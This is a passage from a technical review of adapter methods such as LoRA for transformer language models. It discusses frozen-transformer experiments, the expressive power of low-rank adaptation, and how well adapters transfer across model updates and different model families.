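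A year later, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for transformers in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the attention and feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 and trained new input and output layers, the position vectors and the layer normalisation, which together made up about 0.086% of the network on CIFAR-10. None of their seven tasks involved language. The pretrained model scored higher than a randomly initialised one on six tasks, and both scored 100% on the seventh. At recalling strings of bits, for example, the pretrained model scored 100% and the random one 75.8%. They also reported that the frozen pretrained model did about as well as a transformer trained in full.

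That last claim didn't hold up. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that almost all the original runs had used a single learning rate, just below the point where full training collapses. They repeated four of the tasks with a tuned rate for each model:

| Task | Frozen random, original | Frozen pretrained, original | Frozen random, tuned | Frozen pretrained, tuned | Pretrained, all weights trained, tuned |
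| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListOps | 34.3 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 46.1 | 56.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel per token | 36.1 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 54.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing the sublayers lowered scores by 10 to 13 points on every task except MNIST. Pretrained weights still outperformed random ones, but the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST and grew from 2.5 to 10.5 on the single-pixel version of CIFAR-10. The ListOps scores aren't directly comparable, because Rothermel and colleagues also fixed errors in the data. The original code had cut off long sequences and dropped the closing brackets.

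Some of the pretrained model's advantage may come from the scale of its weights rather than from learned computation. Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and standard deviation in each layer as the pretrained ones. Compared with the default random weights, these raised accuracy on MNIST from 91.7% to 97.2%, close to the pretrained model's 98.0%, and on ListOps from 34.3% to 37.4%, but lowered it on both versions of CIFAR-10. These runs also used the untuned learning rate, so the comparison is rough. Still, a random network needs suitably scaled weights to be a fair control.

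None of this directly tests BERT's adapters, since a random transformer may do better on images than on questions about a paragraph. The strongest evidence for reuse in BERT was the SQuAD result, where adapters of size 2 scored 89.9. A matching control would put the same adapters in a BERT with random weights of the right scale. A very low score would support the case for reuse, but if the score were near 89.9, the SQuAD result would no longer be evidence for it.

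### When an adapter can replace the network

With enough trainable parameters, an adapter no longer needs anything the frozen model has learned. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that LoRA of sufficient rank can turn almost any fully connected network into any other of the same width, provided the target is no deeper. The idea is easiest to see with two frozen matrices and no nonlinearity. Let $\bar W$ be the target and $E = \bar W - W_2W_1$ the error to remove. Split $E$ into $E_1 + E_2$, each of rank at most $R$, and set

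$$\Delta W_1 = W_2^{-1}E_1, \qquad \Delta W_2 = E_2\,(W_1+\Delta W_1)^{-1}$$

Multiplying out then gives

$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1) = W_2W_1 + E_1 + E_2 = \bar W$$

Two updates of rank $R$ can therefore remove an error of rank $2R$, and $L$ updates can remove one of rank $LR$.

Zeng and Lee extend this to ReLU networks by also training the biases. A large enough bias keeps every unit in a layer active, which makes the layer linear, so a group of frozen layers can imitate one layer of the target. If the frozen network has $L$ layers of width $D$ and the target has $\bar L$ layers, a rank of about $D\bar L/L$ is enough. In an experiment with width 16, four frozen layers and a two-layer target, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as predicted.

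The theorem requires bounded inputs, and certain matrices in its construction must be invertible. Random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, so the frozen network doesn't need to have learned anything. For transformers of equal size, a rank of half the vector width is enough. However, the proof leaves out skip connections, so it doesn't cover models with a residual stream. The proof also shows only that suitable adapters exist, and gradient descent may not find them.

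For a square matrix, LoRA with a rank of half the width trains as many numbers as the matrix contains, so its ability to replace the matrix is hardly surprising. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested ranks up to 2,048 in Llama 2 7B, which is half that model's width. Half the width of GPT-3 would be 6,144, but Hu and colleagues needed only rank 1 to come within half a point of full fine-tuning on WikiSQL. The theorem can explain this result only if the frozen model was already close to a solution, because the rank it requires depends on the rank of the error. LoRA could succeed at high rank even with random frozen weights, so only success at low rank is evidence about the pretrained ones.

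The construction also shows that an adapter can depend completely on its base model without using any of that model's computation. Since $E$ contains $-W_2W_1$, the updates cancel everything the frozen matrices computed together. But the same updates would generally fail with any other frozen matrices, because $\Delta W_1$ contains the inverse of $W_2$. So an adapter's failure in another model is not evidence that it was using modules in the first.

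### Keeping the adapter and updating the model

Software companies treat adapters as tied to one version of a model. For example, Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* requires developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit for its on-device language model, because each version contains files for a particular model. The last toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for a successor in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple replied that it no longer supports adapters as of that version. These rules don't show how badly an old adapter would perform in a new model.

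The results most favorable to reusing adapters in a changed model come from Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*. They trained LoRA adapters for seven tasks in Mistral-7B, trained the base model further on general instructions, and added the old adapters, unchanged, to the updated model. On six tasks, the old adapters scored within about a point of newly trained ones. On RTE, for example, the updated model scored 75.1% without an adapter, 89.2% with the old one and 89.9% with a new one. On the seventh task, GSM8K, the old adapter scored 6 points higher than the new one.

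Khan and colleagues explain this by arguing that the difference between an old and a new adapter is negligible, since it was 79 to 194 times smaller than the whole adapted weights. But an adapter is also small compared with the weights it modifies, and leaving it out would lower the score on RTE by 14 points, so a small difference in weights can still matter.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found more damage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further, in turn on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, and after each stage they tested an adapter trained in the original model. The adapter always did worse than in the original model, though better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, so the amount of further training doesn't by itself determine how well an old adapter works.

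Starting from the old adapter also made retraining faster. After a different update, a new adapter took about 71 hours to reach 91% on MNLI. Starting from the old adapter took about 32 hours, and Xu and colleagues' own method took 8. Their method starts from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and a low-rank version of the change in the base model, and at first penalises moving away from that starting point. Accuracy depended heavily on the weights. In a preliminary test on newsgroup posts, it was 35.6% with both weights at 1, and 77.2% with 0.6 for the base model's change and 1.9 for the adapter. The 35.6% figure doesn't cleanly measure how an unchanged adapter performs, because the method, as defined, adds the mixture to the updated model, which already contains the base model's change.

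In both studies the main "updates" were LoRA training at rank 64, which is a mild change compared with what a developer may do between releases. (Khan and colleagues report that their result also holds when all the base model's weights change.)

### Moving between real releases

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, used models that their developers had actually released. They trained rank-16 adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. The new model always had a general film-tagging adapter available, trained on other people's tags. These are average accuracies, where "relearned" means that a new adapter was trained on the old adapted model's answers:

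| Change of base model | Old model, old adapter | New model, general adapter | Old adapter moved | Relearned | Retrained on the person's tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B to its 2507 version | 58.9 | 44.5 | 51.6 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 43.3 | 8.9 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 | 46.7 | not possible | 59.5 | 61.2 |

The 2507 version of Qwen3-4B has the same architecture and vocabulary as the original, so the old adapter loads without changes. Copying it lowered scores by 7.2 points overall, and 18 of the 19 people's scores fell, but it kept about half of the advantage over the general adapter. Copying also made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong, though most of that isn't specific to copying, since retraining did the same to 17%.

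Only some of the adapter's matrices fit both Phi models. Copying those changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points over no adapter. LoRASuite, a published method for converting adapters between models, produced the 8.9% in the table, far below the 26.3% that the new model scored without an adapter. Zhuomin Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of the method for this pair of models, and it produced unusually large weight changes, so the result may be weak evidence about conversion in general. Copying is impossible between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B because Qwen3.5-4B has fewer layers and three-quarters of its layers use a different kind of attention.

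Relearning worked in all three cases. The old adapted model gives a probability for each tag on at most 128 stored film descriptions, and a new adapter learns to reproduce these probabilities without the person's original tags. When the old model used the general adapter to produce the probabilities instead, accuracy after the three changes of generation (the two in the table and a smaller Qwen pair) was only 43% to 44%, so the personal adapter's probabilities clearly carried the preferences. On a phone, moving to Qwen3.5-4B by relearning took 38 minutes, compared with about 10 for retraining on the tags.

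*GRAFT* (2026) describes Trans-LoRA as a similar method that generates its own examples from a few samples of the task. These methods transfer an adapter's behaviour, but the new adapter may produce the same answers by a different computation, so their success isn't evidence that the adapter is a portable module.

*GRAFT* takes an ordinary LoRA from one model as the starting point for training in another. Whether that helps depends on the alternative. Xu and colleagues saved time compared with starting from scratch. After the Qwen refresh, starting from the copied adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for retraining and 5.1 points for relearning, compared with starting from an adapter already trained for film tagging in the new model.

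### How an untouched model can still hold an adapter in place

An adapter has to read and write vectors in the form that the frozen weights use. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. In model A, the first represents a question and the second represents politeness. Model B is the same model with the two coordinates swapped and all its weights adjusted to match, so it gives exactly the same answers. An adapter trained in A makes replies to questions polite by reading the first coordinate and adding its value to the second:

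| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stream for a question | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Original adapter adds | (0, 1), politeness | (0, 0), nothing |
| Adapter with swapped coordinates adds | (0, 0), nothing | (1, 0), politeness |

The same holds for any invertible change of coordinates $Q$, leaving normalisation aside. If model B's stream is $Qh$ wherever model A's is $h$, a bottleneck adapter's correction has to change from $W_{\text{up}}f(W_{\text{down}}h)$ to

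$$QW_{\text{up}}\,f(W_{\text{down}}Q^{-1}\,Qh)$$

With vectors as columns, B needs the matrices $QW_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}Q^{-1}$. Copying the old matrices fails even though both models contain the same modules, if they contain any.

Shared coordinates would account for much of the pattern in the experiments. Further training starts from the old weights, so it should keep most of their coordinates, and an adapter copied into the further-trained model still partly works. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates.

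Several methods therefore try to convert the coordinates without retraining. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter during training to directions that the base model's own weights already use, then projects it onto the corresponding directions of a related model. These adapters kept a visual style when moved between versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, while ordinary LoRA adapters lost it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports style transfer close to direct training, with larger differences when the architecture also changed. Visual style is a modest test, because a model could produce it with a fairly uniform shift. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the weight matrices to move adapters between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and reports that this works without any data.

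*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also learns a conversion, but from activations. It covers 42 ordered pairs of language models, and its maps let steering vectors from one model work in another. Since a steering vector is the simplest kind of adapter, this is some of the better evidence that separately trained models share usable directions. The maps also show that layers correspond in rough order of depth, but one layer typically matches a mixture of several, so a converter that pairs layers one to one may fail even when the models compute similar things.

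### A result that would show a portable module

A convincing test would take two models trained from different random starts, so that shared ancestry couldn't explain a success. One would fit a single conversion between their activations on general text, freeze it, and use it to move many low-rank adapters for different tasks. Fitting the conversion on the tasks themselves would be retraining under another name. The useful measure is the share of the possible gain that survives:

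$$\frac{\text{converted adapter} - \text{no adapter}}{\text{newly trained adapter} - \text{no adapter}}$$

If this value were close to 1 on most tasks, the adapters would have to be using something that both models compute. But if adapters for unrelated tasks, moved with the same conversion, produced the same gain, the improvement might only reflect a better answer format. A constant vector trained for each task and moved in the same way would show how much a fixed shift can achieve.

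One would then ablate frozen sublayers in both models to connect the result to particular modules. If a task's adapter relies on a few sublayers in the first model, it should rely on their counterparts in the second, and ablating other sublayers should matter much less. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the conversion itself might be poor. To check the conversion, one could train simple classifiers on the first model's activations and test whether they still work on converted activations from the second.
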